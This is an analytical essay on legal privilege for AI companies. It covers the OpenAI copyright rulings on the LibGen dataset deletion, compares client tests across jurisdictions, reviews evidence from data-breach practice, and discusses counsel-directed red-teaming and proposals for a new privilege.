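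Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's general counsel. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath that CEO Sam Altman* (2026) quotes her as saying that Kwon's account and Altman's "were not the same thing". Gizmodo's *Anonymous Sources Detail Sam Altman's Alleged Untrustworthiness in New Report* gives a less direct account of what appears to be the same exchange, relaying a *New Yorker* article about memos by Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder. In that version, the general counsel replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression".

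When Altman testified the following week, Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy. He replied "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) reports that he also called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Both answers were general and did not address Murati's account of this conversation.

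None of these accounts suggests that privilege rules caused the discrepancy. Murati plainly thought Altman had told her something untrue, but advice can also change without anyone lying. "No law requires this review" can become "legal says we don't need the review" after one retelling. The company's own policy may still require the review, and the lawyer may have considered only what the law requires.

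Murati was senior enough to ask the general counsel, but an engineer whose manager says "legal is fine with it" may not know which lawyer to ask, or may feel that asking would look like an accusation. The company could instead send the engineer counsel's written advice, including the question counsel was answering. If she needs the advice for her work and keeps it confidential, neither English nor US federal law would normally treat sharing it with her as giving up the privilege.

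## What have courts decided about AI companies' messages to their lawyers?

Copyright lawsuits against OpenAI in New York have produced unusually detailed rulings on messages between an AI company and its lawyers. In October 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over most of a disputed set of Slack messages and emails because they were not legal advice. In November, she ruled that OpenAI had also waived privilege over its in-house lawyers' messages about deleting two collections of pirated books. The judge in charge of the case overturned the November ruling in February 2026. The disputes were about the purpose of each message and whether OpenAI had waived privilege, and the employees' rank played no visible part in the outcome.

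### Why the authors wanted the lawyers' messages

Stein (2026), in *Opinion & Order*, traced the dispute to 2018, when an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis (LibGen). OpenAI used the books to make two datasets, Books1 and Books2, and trained the language models GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on those datasets. It deleted both datasets in mid-2022, about a year before the first lawsuit over its training on books.

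The authors suing OpenAI found this suspicious. In a December 2025 brief, they said that OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper had described the datasets only as "internet-based books corpora", while staff knew them as LibGen1 and LibGen2 (Class Plaintiffs, 2025). They added that, by its own account, OpenAI had never deleted any other training dataset.

OpenAI's reasons matter because damages depend partly on its state of mind. A US court can award up to $150,000 for each work if the infringement was wilful. The usual minimum is $750, but a defendant who proves it acted in good faith may pay as little as $200. Tens of millions of books and articles are at issue in the cases against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Risks Billions as Court Weighs Privilege in Copyright Row* (2025). Anthropic settled a similar claim for $1.5 billion in August 2025, after the writers suing it had also asked for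 its lawyers' messages.

The deletion alone proves little, because a company might delete pirated books to hide them or because its lawyers have told it to stop keeping them. In the Anthropic case, Judge Alsup had criticised the company for storing such books permanently instead of deleting them. Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases, described the companies' position as "damned if you do, damned if you don't". The lawyers' messages could show why a company deleted the books.

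### Messages that were not legal advice

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ruled on the first group of documents on 1 October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reported that the documents included messages about training, the deletion of LibGen and ways to obtain more books.

OpenAI had withheld an entire Slack conversation about deleting LibGen. Its ten participants included Jason Kwon, the lawyer whom Mira Murati consulted about the safety board. Wang found most of the messages "plainly devoid of any request for legal advice", in a passage reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion* (2025). Counsel's only contribution was Kwon's change of the channel's name from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear". Wang held that the new name was not privileged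 either, because a title is protected only if it reveals privileged information by itself.

The other documents were closer to the everyday work of technical staff. Favro, in *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information*, describes a spreadsheet of prompts and the model's outputs. OpenAI said that in-house counsel had advised staff to work together on copyright compliance, and that employees and lawyers had then written the prompts. Wang held that the spreadsheet was a business document. It had no comments from counsel and was not labeled privileged or confidential. Two entries suggested contacting in-house counsel, but this was not enough to make the spreadsheet privileged.

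Many safety evaluations produce a very similar record, in which testers write down what they asked a model and how it answered. If counsel wants such a test in order to advise on liability, the company has a better claim to privilege, but the document or the messages around it need to show that purpose. Trower's ruling on the committee minutes showed that a label alone is not enough. But Wang counted the lack of a label against OpenAI, so leaving it off a privileged document carries some risk.

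OpenAI also withheld Slack messages about model safety and training, which it said included earlier legal advice. In some, employees considered not following legal advice but did not say what the advice was. In others, they asked whether the lawyers had answered a question, without saying what the question was. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce these messages because they did not disclose any advice. She let OpenAI black out parts of other messages that disclosed advice.

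This can produce awkward results. If an engineer writes "counsel says the release would breach our framework" and her manager replies "let's ignore legal and ship it", an opponent probably can't see the engineer's sentence but probably can see the reply, which may do the company more harm. The opponent then learns that managers considered disregarding their lawyers, but not whether the advice was cautious, mistaken or about something minor.

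OpenAI's general counsel had also directed the company to set up a Slack channel for seeking and giving legal advice on copyright and products. Wang accepted that some of the messages were privileged but refused to protect the whole channel. She reviewed each message individually, as she would emails, and ordered OpenAI to disclose several that neither sought nor gave legal advice. A separate legal channel therefore does not protect ordinary business messages that employees post in it.

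Favro points out that Wang accepted that legal advice can cover technical subjects. She protected lawyers' concerns about model safety and training, and their advice on technical risks. OpenAI lost most of the disputed claims because of what the individual messages contained.

### What OpenAI said about the deletion

The harder dispute concerned what the lawyers themselves had said about deleting Books1 and Books2. It began with a phrase in a letter about something else. OpenAI's position then developed as follows, on Stein's account:

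- **March and April 2024:** OpenAI told the authors, and then the court, that it had deleted the datasets "due to" their non-use. It was explaining why it could not easily produce them.
- **January 2025:** Michael Trinh, an associate general counsel at OpenAI, testified that the decision had involved legal counsel. OpenAI's lawyers told him not to answer further questions about it because the answers were privileged.
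- **May 2025:** OpenAI said the reasons were privileged, but that it was not stopping the authors from exploring non-use as a cause of the deletion.
- **June 2025:** It withdrew the two 2024 documents and replaced them with versions that left out non-use as a reason. It also said it would not put forward any non-privileged reason in the litigation.
- **July 2025:** Trinh testified again, and OpenAI's lawyers told him not to answer a question about non-privileged facts. Five days later, OpenAI said it did not believe there were any non-privileged reasons.

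The Class Plaintiffs counted five inconsistent positions from OpenAI, but OpenAI (2025) argued in its brief that it had only ever held one. It said that its reasons were privileged, but the fact that it had stopped using the datasets was not. According to OpenAI, "due to" was a clumsy way of saying that non-use had prompted a discussion with in-house counsel.

That is a strained reading of "due to". Most people who read that a company deleted data due to non-use would take non-use to be the reason. Rebecca Roiphe, a law professor at New York Law School, told Bloomberg Law that giving a reason was "pretty damning" for OpenAI, even if the wording was accidental.

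The distinction behind OpenAI's argument is sounder. A company can stop using a dataset in 2021, ask its lawyers in 2022 what to do with it, and then delete it because of their advice. An opponent can find out when the company last used the data without learning what the lawyers said. In this case, the parties also disagree about when OpenAI stopped using the datasets. The authors say the datasets were still in use when OpenAI deleted them.

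At least one of the employees who carried out the deletion seems to have known very little about the reasons. Long Ouyang testified that in-house counsel had told him to delete the datasets. The message contained only the instruction, and he assumed the reason was copyright. Another employee wrote that there were "legal reasons" for the deletion but did not say what they were. OpenAI relied on both examples to show that it had never disclosed its lawyers' advice. The examples also show that an employee can carry out a decision led by lawyers without knowing enough to tell whether the lawyers had the facts right.

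### The finding of waiver

On 24 November 2025, Wang ruled that OpenAI had waived its privilege, for three reasons.

The judge first assumed, as OpenAI claimed, that every reason for the deletion was privileged. On that assumption, non-use was a privileged reason, and OpenAI had disclosed it in 2024. But according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, she also wrote that it "strains credulity" to call the reasons privileged, because privilege does not protect facts.

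Next, she held that OpenAI had made its privilege claims a "moving target." It left its original explanation on the court's docket for 15 months, then claimed privilege over all the reasons, withdrew part of that claim, and later claimed privilege over all of them again.

Her third reason mattered most for other companies. OpenAI had denied wilfully infringing copyright. Wang thought this amounted to arguing that it had acted in good faith, so the authors were entitled to see what its lawyers had told it. Privilege "cannot at once be used as a shield and a sword", in the words of an earlier case that the Class Plaintiffs quoted. This means a company can't tell a jury that it believed its conduct was lawful and then hide legal advice that might show otherwise.

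Wang ordered OpenAI to produce its 2022 communications with in-house counsel about the reasons for the deletion, along with the internal references to LibGen that it had withheld as privileged. She also ordered the in-house lawyers who took part in the discussions to testify for up to two hours each. She suspended production of the documents on 4 December while OpenAI challenged the ruling.

Her third reason would have made privilege very easy to lose in cases about wilful wrongdoing. Claimants often allege that a company acted wilfully, and companies nearly always deny it. If that denial were enough to lose privilege, an opponent could obtain the lawyers' messages just by making the allegation. Employees would have little reason to trust that what they told counsel would stay confidential.

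### Judge Stein's reversal

Judge Sidney Stein heard OpenAI's challenge on 16 January 2026. He said the messages might be privileged but that OpenAI's wavering was "not a good look", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). A district judge can set aside a magistrate judge's order on this kind of question only if it is clearly erroneous or contrary to law. On 6 February, Stein held that all three of Wang's reasons for finding waiver contained such errors.

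He held first that the phrase "due to non-use" did not reveal anything a lawyer had said and was therefore not privileged. A company cannot waive privilege by disclosing something that was never privileged. This holding rejected the premise that Wang had adopted from OpenAI.

Stein found that OpenAI had consistently claimed privilege for its communications with lawyers about the deletion. He called its later statement that there were "no non-privileged reasons" inartful, and said its lawyers had been wrong to stop Trinh from answering a question about non-privileged facts. But he found that these mistakes did not justify taking away OpenAI's privilege. Companies that had lost privilege in other cases had, for example, rewritten their lists of privileged documents to suit a new legal argument.

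He also rejected the idea that denying wilfulness means claiming good faith. The authors have to prove that OpenAI acted wilfully, and they might fail even if OpenAI could not prove that it acted innocently. OpenAI would lose its privilege only if it relied on its lawyers' advice, or on its own belief that it was acting lawfully.

OpenAI had promised not to do that. It told Stein that it would defend the case on other grounds, such as fair use, a rule that permits some copying without permission. Wang had offered to let OpenAI keep its privilege if it gave up both a good-faith defence and any factual argument against wilfulness. Stein required it to give up only the good-faith defence.

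The promise still limits what OpenAI can argue. Stein gave the example of testimony that OpenAI employees believed their activities were lawful, which would put the company's state of mind at issue even if the witness never mentioned a lawyer. Even if an engineer honestly believed that she could use a dataset, the company can't present that belief to the jury and also keep its lawyers' messages confidential. Another judge in the same district had found a waiver in October 2025 in a separate case against Elon Musk, where the defendants intended to argue that they believed in good faith that they had acted lawfully after consulting counsel.

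An AI company sued over a dangerous release would face the same choice. It could deny acting wilfully and show what tests it ran and what they found. But if it also argued that it released the model because it believed this was lawful, it would risk having to disclose its lawyers' advice, including any warnings.

Stein found only that OpenAI had not waived the privilege in its communications with lawyers. He did not hold that its reasons for deleting the datasets were privileged, though OpenAI had asked him to. A reason for acting isn't a communication, and consulting counsel first does not make every business decision privileged. But when lawyers lead the discussion, asking why the company acted may come very close to asking what they advised, and neither judge fully resolved that difficulty.

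His ruling fits the usual distinction between facts and communications, and seems right on the law. But it means the authors can test the innocuous explanation only by asking when OpenAI last used the data, who deleted it and how. The answers may be enough to show that the explanation is false, though they are much less likely to show that it is true but incomplete.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal and 88 million logs of its models' outputs, but postponed a decision on the authors' request for sanctions, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported.

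### The crime-fraud exception

The authors also made an argument that did not depend on anything OpenAI had said in court. They relied on the rule that privilege does not protect communications that further a crime or fraud. For example, a client charged with theft has privilege when he asks a lawyer to defend him, but not when he asks how to hide the stolen goods.

To use the crime-fraud exception in the New York federal courts, an opponent must show probable cause to believe that the message itself furthered the crime or fraud and that someone intended it to help or conceal the criminal activity. It isn't enough that the message would be useful evidence of the crime.

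The authors argued that OpenAI had deleted the books to conceal criminal copyright infringement, and they called the deletion spoliation, the improper destruction of evidence. They pointed out that both in-house counsel and outside litigation lawyers had been involved in the decision. Roiphe said it would be "remarkable" if OpenAI's outside law firms had recommended destroying the data. Nathan Mammen, a partner at Snell & Wilmer, called the argument the "nuclear option" and said he had never seen anyone use it in a copyright case.

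Wang read a sample of the documents in private and rejected both versions of the argument. She reasoned that the alleged crime was downloading pirated books, so any messages about deleting them must have come later and could not have furthered it. On spoliation, she found it was not enough that OpenAI had deleted the data while facing "substantial legal uncertainty".

Stein agreed with her. He thought her conclusion was especially well founded because OpenAI had later recovered copies of the datasets and given them to the authors, who say the copies are incomplete.

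The reasoning on concealment is the weaker part of these rulings. The order of events is a good answer to the claim that the lawyers' messages helped with the downloading, but it doesn't fully answer the claim that they helped cover it up, since people usually conceal a crime after committing it. The recovered copies don't settle this either, because handing them over during a lawsuit is weak evidence of what anyone intended in 2022. Still, the authors had to show probable cause, and Wang had read some of the messages before deciding they hadn't.

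In her November ruling, she also wrote that the messages were "likely probative of willfulness", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). Since Stein's decision, privilege can keep these messages from a jury, even though a judge thought they were likely to help it decide the case. Lord Scott had accepted this kind of drawback in *Three Rivers (No 6)*.

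English law has a similar rule, the iniquity exception, which also covers some other kinds of serious dishonesty. As in the United States, a client can still get confidential legal advice about something they have already done.

Neither exception would normally cover an AI company's request for advice about a risky release, even if the release later harmed someone. A company that asks whether it may lawfully release a model is using its lawyers for the purpose that privilege exists to protect. That would change if a regulator had demanded the results of a failed test and an executive asked counsel how to destroy them secretly. The engineer's good faith would not necessarily preserve privilege in that case, because the exception depends on what the company was using its lawyers to do.

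### How much the client test mattered

Copyright is federal law, so federal privilege law, including *Upjohn*, governed the dispute. OpenAI's December brief cited *Upjohn* only to state the privilege's purpose and the rule that the privilege does not cover underlying facts. The Class Plaintiffs' brief in reply did not cite it. Many of the people in the messages were technical staff, but neither side's main arguments in those briefs depended on whether any of them was senior enough to count as the client.

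Stein did not address who the client was. In the October ruling, Wang had looked at whether each message asked for legal advice or contained it. A message that did neither would have failed that test whether a chief scientist or a junior engineer sent it.

This is only one case, and parties rarely argue a point that the Supreme Court has largely settled against them, so the lack of argument about rank does not prove that rank never matters. It could still matter in a state that keeps the control-group test, or if the person who wrote to counsel was a contractor or had already left the company. But the lack of argument suggests that for a current employee in federal court, the client test is usually easy to meet, and the main dispute will be about purpose or waiver.

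An English court would probably also have found that the ten-person Slack conversation was not privileged, since most of it had nothing to do with seeking legal advice. Counsel's own advice about the deletion would probably have been privileged, as it was in New York. But English law would have treated any questions or information that researchers sent to counsel in the legal channel differently. Wang could protect such a message if it asked for advice, whereas an English judge could have protected it under legal advice privilege only if the researcher belonged to the client group.

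The October ruling is also relevant to the old objection that a wide definition of the client would let companies hide bad news. OpenAI had the benefit of the wide definition and still lost most of its disputed claims, including some over messages about model safety. The requirement of a legal purpose prevented much of the secrecy that the English rule prevents by limiting who counts as the client, but not all of it. The authors still did not get the messages in which OpenAI and its lawyers discussed why to delete the books.

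## Do the tests change what technical staff tell lawyers?

The definition of the client probably has little direct effect on what engineers tell lawyers, because few junior employees seem to think about privilege. It may have more effect on what lawyers let engineers write down. American lawyers who handle data breaches often discourage written reports and keep technical staff out of discussions, even though US federal law defines the client broadly. The studies described here are all American, and none compares a narrow definition with a broad one or looks at AI companies.

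### One failed test, six documents

When the evaluation engineer finds a failed test two days before a release, several documents are likely to follow. In this example, nobody contemplates litigation. The engineer has no authority to take legal advice for the company and no say in whether the release goes ahead. Her manager, the head of safety, has both, so he belongs to the client group in England and to the control group in an American state that still uses the control group test. The table shows whether each document would probably be privileged.

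| Document | England | US federal courts | Control-group states | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's unprompted message asking counsel whether the release can go ahead | No | Probably | Probably not | Probably |
| Her report of the failure to her manager, who forwards it to counsel | No | Only if she wrote it so that the company could get legal advice | Probably not | Only if getting legal advice was the dominant purpose |
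| Counsel's notes of an interview with her | No, unless they reveal the tenor of counsel's advice | Yes | Probably not | Probably |
| A routine evaluation report copied to counsel | No | No | No | No |
| Her manager's note to another member of the client group about what to ask counsel | Yes, if seeking advice is the dominant purpose | Probably | Probably | Yes, on the same condition |
| Counsel's advice, sent back to her team | Yes, if they need it and keep it confidential | Yes, on the same conditions | Uncertain | Probably |

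None of the four rules protects the routine report, because the company would have produced it even without lawyers. Most of a safety team's writing is of this kind, so the choice of rule affects a fairly small part of the written record.

The rules treat the engineer's message differently because they differ on when an employee speaks for the company. She fails the English test because she does not take legal advice for the company, and she fails the test in a control-group state because she does not help decide how the company acts on that advice. A US federal court would probably protect her message, even though no superior told her to write it. A Hong Kong court would look at her purpose, but might also ask whether the company had authorised her to approach its lawyers.

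Whether her report to her manager is privileged depends on why she wrote it. If engineers at the company always report failed tests to their managers, forwarding the report to a lawyer does not make it privileged anywhere. If the manager had asked her to set out the facts so that he could get legal advice, a US federal court or a Hong Kong court would probably protect her report. An English court would not, however carefully he had worded the request. His covering email asking counsel for advice is a separate document, and it would be privileged under all four rules.

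US and English law differ most clearly on interview notes. The US Supreme Court protected what Upjohn's employees told the company's counsel, while an English judge refused to protect what RBS's employees told the bank's. The two systems differ much less on the manager's note to his colleague, although the English position rests on a single High Court ruling from April 2026.

English courts generally let a company share legal advice with its engineers without losing privilege, but courts in control-group states may not. Troutman Pepper's *Evaluating Stand-Alone Privilege for Cybersecurity Info* (2019) warned that a court in those states could treat showing legal advice to an IT analyst as a waiver. Unlike an English company, a company there therefore has a reason to keep its engineers from reading the advice.

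### Why a narrow client might mean poorer information

Suppose a company's lawyers want to learn the facts while creating as few damaging documents as possible. Under the English rule, what the head of safety writes to them can be privileged, but anything the engineer writes to them is open to disclosure. The obvious response is for the lawyers to get the engineer's information through the head of safety.

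Details can get lost each time a finding is retold, so counsel may advise on a different problem from the one the engineer found, even if nobody lies. Say the engineer finds that the model failed 14 of 200 attempts, and that all 14 failures happened when it had access to a web browser. She tells her manager, who tells counsel that the model failed "in some configurations". Counsel assumes these are obscure and advises that a warning to users will be enough, but most customers will use the model with a browser.

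Counsel could telephone an engineer instead of emailing her. In England the call would be no more privileged than an email, and an opponent could ask her about it under oath. But it would leave no document, and her memory of it would fade. Lawyers who reason this way will also tell engineers not to write down their theories about what went wrong, which reduces the evidence against the company but also leaves less information for the next engineer who has to repair the model.

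A narrow test also gives lawyers a reason to rely on litigation privilege. Once a lawsuit is reasonably in contemplation, that privilege can cover what any employee tells counsel, whether or not the employee belongs to the client group. A cautious lawyer might put off interviewing engineers until someone threatens to sue, by which time the model may have harmed people. Or she might describe the inquiry from the start as preparation for a claim. Its questions would then tend to focus more on whether the company is liable than on why the model failed.

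It is also plausible that the engineer will report the failure whatever the rule is. She needs an answer before the launch, reporting failures is part of her job, and keeping quiet could look worse for her later. Privilege would give her little personal protection anyway, since it belongs to the company, which can waive it.

These predictions are partly about different people. Engineers might speak just as freely under either rule while their lawyers behave quite differently, so the evidence on each group should be assessed separately.

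### Do employees think about privilege?

Privilege can make employees more candid only if they know about it. Thornburg (1993), in *Sanctifying Secrecy*, reviewed the relevant studies and found little support for the usual assumption that privilege increases candor. Thornburg was arguing for abolishing the corporate privilege completely, so she had a reason to stress the doubts.

The most relevant of these studies is Vincent Alexander's 1989 survey of 182 corporate lawyers, executives and federal judges in New York City. According to Thornburg, the lawyers believed senior managers knew about the privilege and middle managers were less aware of it. They thought few employees below middle management believed their communications were privileged or even considered the question. Most technical staff at an AI company would fall into this last group.

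A study by University of Iowa law students suggests the same conclusion. Of the corporate lawyers it covered, 69.3% said they had at some time raised confidentiality when interviewing employees. Employees showed concern about confidentiality only 28.8% of the time, and the students found no significant link between lawyers raising the subject and employees worrying about it.

Research on individual clients also offers little support for the candour argument. A 1962 study in the Yale Law Journal found that lawyers were much more convinced than the public that privilege encourages full disclosure. In a 1980s study by Fred Zacharias, 11.3% of clients admitted withholding information from their lawyers despite the existing protection. Neither result rules out a modest effect, since some of the other clients might have withheld information without that protection.

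Criminal defence lawyers gave a much more confident answer in 2005. The *National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers Survey* reported that 95.3% of those who answered expected a "chill" in what clients told them if privilege did not protect it. It also reported that 88.5% said senior employees of their corporate clients knew of the privilege or relied on it, while 61.8% said the same of middle and lower-level employees.

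Those percentages are the shares of lawyers who answered yes, though the survey's summary wrongly describes them as the shares of employees who rely on the privilege. The association emailed a questionnaire called "Is the Attorney-Client Privilege Under Attack?" to its 12,000 members and received 365 responses, about 3%. Lawyers who thought the privilege was under attack were presumably more likely to reply. One lawyer's comment is more informative than the totals. The lawyer had begun warning employees that the company might waive privilege and noticed that they became more hesitant, but added that most "feel like they have little choice but to cooperate".

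Government lawyers are a useful comparison because their clients can rely less on secrecy. Nancy Leong interviewed 25 of them between November 2005 and January 2006 for *Attorney-Client Privilege in the Public Sector*. Most said their clients did not dwell on whether an exchange might become public, and any loss of candour did not stop the lawyers from representing them effectively. This supports the prediction that people who need legal help will ask for it anyway. But public officials are used to scrutiny, so an engineer at a secretive company might react differently.

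All of this evidence is limited because lawyers mostly answered questions about what other people knew and felt. Still, lawyers have strong professional reasons to say that employees care about privilege, so the view of the lawyers in Alexander's study that junior staff hardly considered it deserves some weight. Engineers who have never heard of a narrow test seem unlikely to withhold information because of it. They could do so if the company trained them to keep bad news out of messages to counsel, but then the lawyers' behaviour would be the cause.

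### What lawyers did after data breaches

Cyberattacks provide the best evidence on lawyers' behaviour, because the lawyers who direct the response need technical facts quickly and also fear lawsuits. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) concentrates on the law, and *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) on the technical side. Both papers came from one research project and use the same 69 interviews, so they are not independent evidence.

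Between 2020 and 2022, the researchers held video interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with 28 lawyers, 20 specialists who investigate and contain cyberattacks, 16 people from the insurance industry and five others, including regulators. They reached 70% of the law firms that worked regularly with cyber insurers, and they sent participants a summary of the findings to check. They did not interview companies' own general counsel, the lawyers an AI engineer would most likely contact.

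Many of the lawyers were reacting to a 2020 ruling against the bank Capital One. After a hacker stole data on 100 million of its customers, the bank's outside law firm directed the security company Mandiant to investigate. Mandiant's report went first to the law firm and then to the bank's legal department, its board and some technical employees. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to the customers suing it, because the bank had not shown that the report would have been different without litigation. According to Schwarcz and colleagues, the court stressed that technical and management staff had received the report.

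A purpose test can discourage a company from informing its engineers, just as a narrow client test can. If a court treats sharing a report with engineers as a sign that the report had a business purpose, lawyers have a reason not to share it.

Many lawyers avoided written reports. None of the 23 lawyers interviewed in the project's second stage always encouraged investigators to produce a final written report, and about half normally told them not to. One lawyer said about 75% of his investigations ended in a written report before the ruling, and at most 25% do now. An investigator said formal reports were produced in under 5% of cases, because they would have to "document all the screw ups".

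When a report did exist, lawyers often edited it. One former investigator spent two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want him to write that a particular server was vulnerable. Several lawyers especially disliked written recommendations, because if an expert recommends nine repairs and the company makes three, an opponent can later point to the other six. Some lawyers were also less likely to ask for a report when the company's security had been very poor, so the worst failures may be the least documented.

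Most lawyers also limited strategic conversations to a few decision-makers, whom they called the "control group". In some investigations, the employees who knew the company's systems best joined a call, gave their information and then had to leave. Investigators complained that routing questions through lawyers took time, and that some digital evidence could disappear while they waited. They also compared the process to a game of "telephone", saying that lawyers made mistakes or left parts out when passing on security recommendations.

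The lawyers saw less harm in this. Many thought an oral briefing or a lawyer's memo told the client enough, and some complained that investigators' recommendations were boilerplate or advertisements for further services. Investigators answered that a technical team cannot act on 7,000 network addresses read aloud, and that a security manager needs something in writing to get money for repairs. Woods and colleagues treated these claims as opinions, because people have a reason not to blame their own profession. They suggested that later research could measure outcomes such as how long it takes to contain an attack.

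The interviews describe most of what critics would predict from a narrow client test: oral briefings, missing records, delay, and details lost between the technical expert and the decision-maker. But these problems arose in the United States, where federal courts do not limit the client to senior people. The lawyers worried mainly about whether a court would see a legal purpose, and many of the documents came from outside consultants, not employees. A wide definition of the client therefore does not prevent these problems, and the interviews do not show whether a narrow one makes them worse.

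The study found a different pattern for work done before an attack, which is closer to the engineer's situation. Companies commission security assessments and simulated attacks much as AI companies evaluate models before release. Most lawyers in the study accepted that the resulting documents were hard to protect, but most participants did not think this stopped companies from testing. Finding a weakness early mattered more to companies than the risk that someone would use the report in court.

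The lack of protection affected how some people wrote. One lawyer received a terrible assessment and told the team to leave it as a draft. Another removed "unrealistic deadlines or dramatic language" before the client saw the document. Even if a company keeps testing, its reports can become harder to learn from. For example, an executive who reads that a model has "areas for improvement" may not realise that it failed.

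Schwarcz and colleagues also argue that lawyers overestimate the benefit of this caution. Few cyber incidents lead to lawsuits, and few of those suits reach the stage where the parties exchange documents. They suggest that some specialist law firms emphasise privilege because it keeps them in charge of the work. That criticism would apply less to the large AI companies. Several of them already face many lawsuits, so their lawyers have better grounds for expecting someone to ask for the documents.

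### Red-teaming under counsel's direction

Some lawyers now advise AI companies to try to protect their red-teaming in the same way. Red-teaming is safety testing in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave badly. In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke explain how a company could do this under US federal law. No court had directly ruled on the question when they wrote, but they thought privilege would probably apply if counsel directed the tests in order to advise on legal compliance.

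They advise companies to run two tracks. On the business track, staff test how well the model performs. On the legal track, a different team looks for outputs that could make the company liable, such as copied text or discriminatory hiring decisions. They also say that outside counsel should hire and direct any outside testers, under a contract stating that the work is for legal advice. Only employees who need the results to deal with the legal risks should see them, and the company should disclose as little as possible to regulators and the public.

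Lawyers are useful in such testing. DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) argues that technical teams often cannot foresee legal problems, because a model can work as designed and still produce something unlawful. DLA Piper sells this service, but the point is sound. Its paper also reports that companies often leave the testing until the last minute, after they have made the main development decisions. A legal track that starts then is poorly timed to influence the model's design.

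Separate tracks could make learning harder. Suppose the legal team finds that phrasing questions a certain way makes the model give dangerous medical advice, but the engineers who can fix the model work on the other track. If counsel sends them the full finding, an opponent may argue, as in the Capital One case, that the company really wanted it for business reasons. If counsel sends only an instruction to "strengthen medical safeguards", the engineers must find the fault again themselves and may fix a different one.

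The precedent for two tracks is also weaker than it looks. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke rely on the example of the retailer Target, which kept its lawyers' investigation of a 2013 data breach privileged while a separate team investigated for other purposes. Schwarcz and colleagues point out that payment card companies required that other investigation anyway. None of their interviewees recommended two tracks to protect privilege, and the lawyers who discussed the idea thought it too expensive and unnecessary.

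Keeping the lawyers' investigation separate from the ordinary one failed to protect the report in a later case, described by Milch (2021) in *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity*. Hackers broke into the law firm Clark Hill and published information about a client, Guo Wengui, who then sued. Clark Hill said that its usual security firm had carried out the ordinary investigation and that a second firm had worked for its lawyers. The court found that the second firm had done all the necessary investigating and that its report was not privileged, partly because Clark Hill had shared it with its leaders, its IT team and the FBI. The second firm's report was the better one, so it was useful to people other than the lawyers, and any successful legal investigation would face the same problem.

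AI companies have another reason to be careful with this plan, because the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. This requirement does not automatically defeat privilege in the United States, where Kavanaugh held that privilege covered an investigation required by regulations. But it would make it much harder to show an English court that legal advice was the dominant purpose of the testing.

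The legal track also has a more basic problem under English law, because outside testers and most engineers are not in the client group. Unless litigation is in prospect, most of their reports to counsel would not be privileged in England, even if the track works in a US federal court.

Companies that publish safety results with their models face another difficulty. Eichen and colleagues warn that releasing even a summary of privileged tests can waive privilege in the underlying results. Colorado's AI Act, as DLA Piper described it in 2025, offered a defence to companies that found a violation through red-teaming and then corrected it. To use such a defence, a company would have to show what its testers had found.

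A simpler division of work would probably serve most companies better. Technical staff would run the tests and keep full records, accepting that an opponent may read them. Counsel would then write separate advice on what the results mean legally. That advice could be privileged in both countries, and the company wouldn't have to hide facts from the engineers who need them. It could still run a small legal track for a specific question, such as whether a model reproduces copyrighted books.

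### Proposals for a separate privilege

If lawyers have to be involved before anyone can write candidly, one solution is a privilege that does not depend on lawyers. The Sedona Conference, a research group of judges, lawyers and academics, proposed one for cybersecurity in a 2019 draft. As Troutman Pepper explains, it would protect opinions and assessments prepared in anticipation of or in response to a cyber threat. The privilege would be "qualified", so an opponent could overcome it, as with work product, by showing a substantial need for the material and no other way to get it. A company could also share its findings with law enforcement or other agencies without waiving protection against everyone else.

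In its article, the law firm doubted that the new privilege would bring certainty. Judges would have to decide how immediate a threat must be, and which of an engineer's sentences are opinions and which are facts. Companies might label nearly all their monitoring as a response to a threat. The firm also asked why cybersecurity deserved special treatment when companies face the same uncertainty in other fields, a question AI companies could reasonably ask too.

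Schwarcz and colleagues object that the Sedona privilege, like a similar proposal by the law professor Jeff Kosseff, covers work done before an attack. They found little evidence that fear of disclosure seriously harms that work, so the public would lose evidence and gain little. Companies might bring consultants into routine tasks, such as automated scans, just to hide the results.

The protection they propose would start only when a breach happens. It would cover a company's whole response, including what technical employees write to one another without a lawyer, and sharing the material with insurers or regulators would not waive it. They also suggest a rule of evidence modelled on Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which stops a claimant from using later repairs to prove that the defendant was at fault. In exchange, companies would have to disclose more about serious incidents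 and might have to preserve technical evidence automatically for use in court.

Milch would instead make a company's breach analysis privileged only if the company promptly shared it with an approved cybersecurity body. The logs and other underlying evidence would remain available to opponents. His model is a 2005 US law that protects hospitals' analyses of medical mistakes if the hospitals share them with organisations that work on patient safety. Woods and colleagues also mention that governments could pay for independent investigations of security failures, as the United States does for transport accidents.

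Applying any of this to AI would require deciding what counts as an incident. A data breach is fairly easy to recognise, but a failed test before release is harder to classify because the model has not yet harmed anyone. If the privilege began only after harm, whether it covered the engineer's message two days before launch would still depend on the ordinary client test. If it began with any failed test, it would cover the documents that best show what the company knew when it released the model. Those are the documents an injured user would most need, and the cybersecurity interviews give little reason to think that companies would stop testing without the protection.

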